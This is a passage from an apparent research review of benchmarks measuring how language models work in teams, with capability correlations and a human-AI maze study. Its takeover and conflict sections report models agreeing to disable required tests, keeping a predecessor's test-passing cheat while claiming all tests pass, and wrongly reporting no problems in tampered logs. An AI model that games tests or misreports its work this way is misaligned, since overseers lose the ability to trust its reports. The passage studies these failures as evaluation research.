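The leading models now lose almost nothing in a calm team, much as GPT-5 almost closed the gap in the mazes. A troublesome teammate also causes them a smaller loss, but that loss is still large.

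Part of that remaining loss may not matter much. In the conflict tasks, a teammate pushes for a worse division of supplies and threatens to walk away. The leading models fully passed only 14% of these tests and accepted the teammate's offer in 81% of runs, but the resulting deals still averaged 95% of the value of the best possible deal. When Wu and colleagues scored these tasks by the value of the agreement instead, Gemini 4 Argon's overall score rose from 76.6 to 84.1, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

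Other failures are harder to excuse. In one software task, teammates asked the model to approve switching off a required test. Opus 5.5 agreed in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more did. In another, the model had to check its teammates' work, and one of them had deleted incriminating entries from a log. With 16 teammates, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 wrongly reported no problems in 74% of their combined runs, after opening only some of the logs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened every log in every run.

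### Near-equals who differ as teammates

Wu and colleagues compared 17 models' teamwork scores with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a public measure that combines results in coding, science and other areas. The correlation was 0.92, so general capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in teamwork scores.

The relationship is much weaker among the best models. In the table, "taking over" is the percentage of tests a model passed when it inherited a weaker model's flawed work.

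| Model | Capability index | Overall teamwork | Taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.6 | 71.0 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.4 | 65.3 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.7 | 76.5 | 84 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.6 | 76.6 | 98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.8 | 74.5 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.9 | 51.5 | 80 |

Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 are within a point of each other in capability but 11 points apart as teammates. Opus 5.5 has the highest capability score of all 17 models and ranks fourth in teamwork. Among the five most capable models in the table plus Claude Sonnet 5.5 (56.0 and 65.2), the correlation between capability and teamwork is about −0.5. Six models are far too few to show that capability harms teamwork, but the overall correlation evidently depends on comparing strong models with much weaker ones.

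The comparison is also flawed because the capability figures come from each model's highest reasoning setting, while the teamwork figures come from its default one. With more reasoning, Opus 5.5 rises to 76.8, and Gemini 4 Argon still leads at 82.2, up from its default score. But all six models tested at both settings scored lower in the conflict tasks when they used more reasoning.

### Taking over a weaker model's work

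The takeover tests come closest to mixed-skill interaction. In these tests, a model inherits the messages and files of a weaker model that has cheated on a coding test, gone along with misconduct or written a false record. To pass, the tested model has to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims about it.

The leading models passed 81% of these tests, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Most failures were in coding, where the models failed 56 of 165 takeovers. In 44 of those, the final code still contained the cheat.

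The new model often noticed the cheat but kept it. In one task, Kimi K3 had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one input so that the program would pass a faulty test. When Opus 5.5 took over, it said the test contained a typo, but it kept the line and reported that all the tests passed. When GPT-6 Astra took over, it deleted the line and left the faulty test failing. In a similar task, the earlier model had edited the test itself. Opus restored the original test, while Astra kept the edited version.

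Wu and colleagues showed the new model a list of exactly what its predecessor had changed. Edited tests then survived in 1 of 18 runs, compared with 17 without the list. The list helped much less when the cheat was a special case in the program, which survived in 16 of 24 runs, compared with 22 without the list.

These failures resemble o3's difficulty in rescuing a conversation that weak models had begun. In both cases, a strong model joins after a weaker one has set the direction, and partly follows that direction. In the software handoffs described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 also did somewhat better without the record of Claude Haiku's steps. These results, from three different set-ups, suggest that strong models can be too accepting of a weaker partner's earlier work.

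Capability does not reliably predict this skill. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 80% of its takeover tests and Opus 5.5 passed 64%, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. The tests also measure only one kind of weakness, because Kimi K3's line was a deliberate trick. Honest mistakes might be easier to correct because they are less likely to make a test pass, or harder because they don't look suspicious.

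### Choosing when to use a person

*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the first study in this section to include a human partner. It put a language model and a person in the same five-by-five maze. Each controlled one piece, and the team won when either piece reached the target. Only one piece could move per turn, and the model decided which. It could move its own piece, ask the person to move and recommend a direction, or hand over the move without advice.

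The researchers varied the starting positions. The nearer piece was always five steps from the target, and the other was seven steps away, or five in a tie. The table gives the percentage of games, out of 40 in each case, in which the model's first decision was to involve the person.

| Model | Solved mazes alone | Model closer | Tied | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
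| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three strong models involved the person when doing so offered a shorter route, and almost never otherwise. Command R, a much weaker model, involved the person often but with no sensible pattern. A developer who counted only how often each model involved people might have mistaken Command R for a good collaborator.

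This is evidence that a useful kind of judgement can come with capability, since the instructions never stated who was closer. However, the study had only four human players, all co-authors, and used one type of small maze. Li and colleagues describe the link with capability as an association because they compared only four models.

The person's advantage also came from position rather than skill. The model saw the whole maze, while the person saw only the nearby part. On their first decisions, the models never handed over a move without recommending a direction, so the person was largely a second piece for the model to steer. The instructions called the person a "teammate" without saying that the teammate was human.

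A harder test would vary how often the person goes wrong. In these mazes, a wrong step uses a turn and leaves the piece one step further away. If the person makes the wrong move with probability e, each turn brings the piece closer by 1 − 2e steps on average, so a five-step route takes about

5 / (1 − 2e)

turns. The model's own route takes seven. If the model has to choose one piece and stay with it, the person is the better choice only when e is below 1/7, or about 14%. A model that looked only at distance would behave identically with a careful player and a careless one, and this experiment could not tell it apart from a model that allows for mistakes.

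### Capability or training?

These results could mean that teamwork improves with capability, so developers mainly need to wait. The calm-team results, the selective use of a human partner and the strong overall correlation support this reading. The results could also mean that capability solves only part of the problem, and developers have to train for the rest. The differences between models of near-equal capability and the failures in takeovers support this second reading, and the pairs with GPT-4.1-nano support it more weakly.

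The leading models passed at least 93% of the benchmark's tests of refusing unsafe requests and reporting misconduct, but 45% of those that required them to notice and respond to an upset colleague. Wu and colleagues point out that safety is a core focus when developers train these models. This suggests that models become reliable teammates in the ways their developers target, although no experiment here varied the training to test this.

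Tandem training and practice across many kitchens both produced better partners, though tandem training helped only a little. Neither method addresses a partner who hides a mistake or insists on a bad plan. Simple instructions recovered over a third of the loss in Sun and colleagues' puzzles, so some of the remaining loss may also be recoverable without training.

We think the first reading is roughly right for competent, cooperative partners, and the second is more plausible for weaker ones. Most of the evidence is about teamwork in general, because copies of a model are equally skilled and a pushy teammate may be highly competent. Only the pairs of unequal models and the takeover tests directly involve a weaker partner, and they show less benefit from extra capability at the top.

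Progress also widens the skill gap between a model and a human partner, because the person, unlike a copy of the model, does not become a better programmer when the model improves. GPT-5 lost about 0.20 when its partner was GPT-4.1-nano instead of a copy of itself, while the less capable DeepSeek V4 Pro lost about 0.08. If that pattern holds with people, each new model will have more to lose from working with a person instead of a copy of itself, even if it also becomes somewhat better at working with people.
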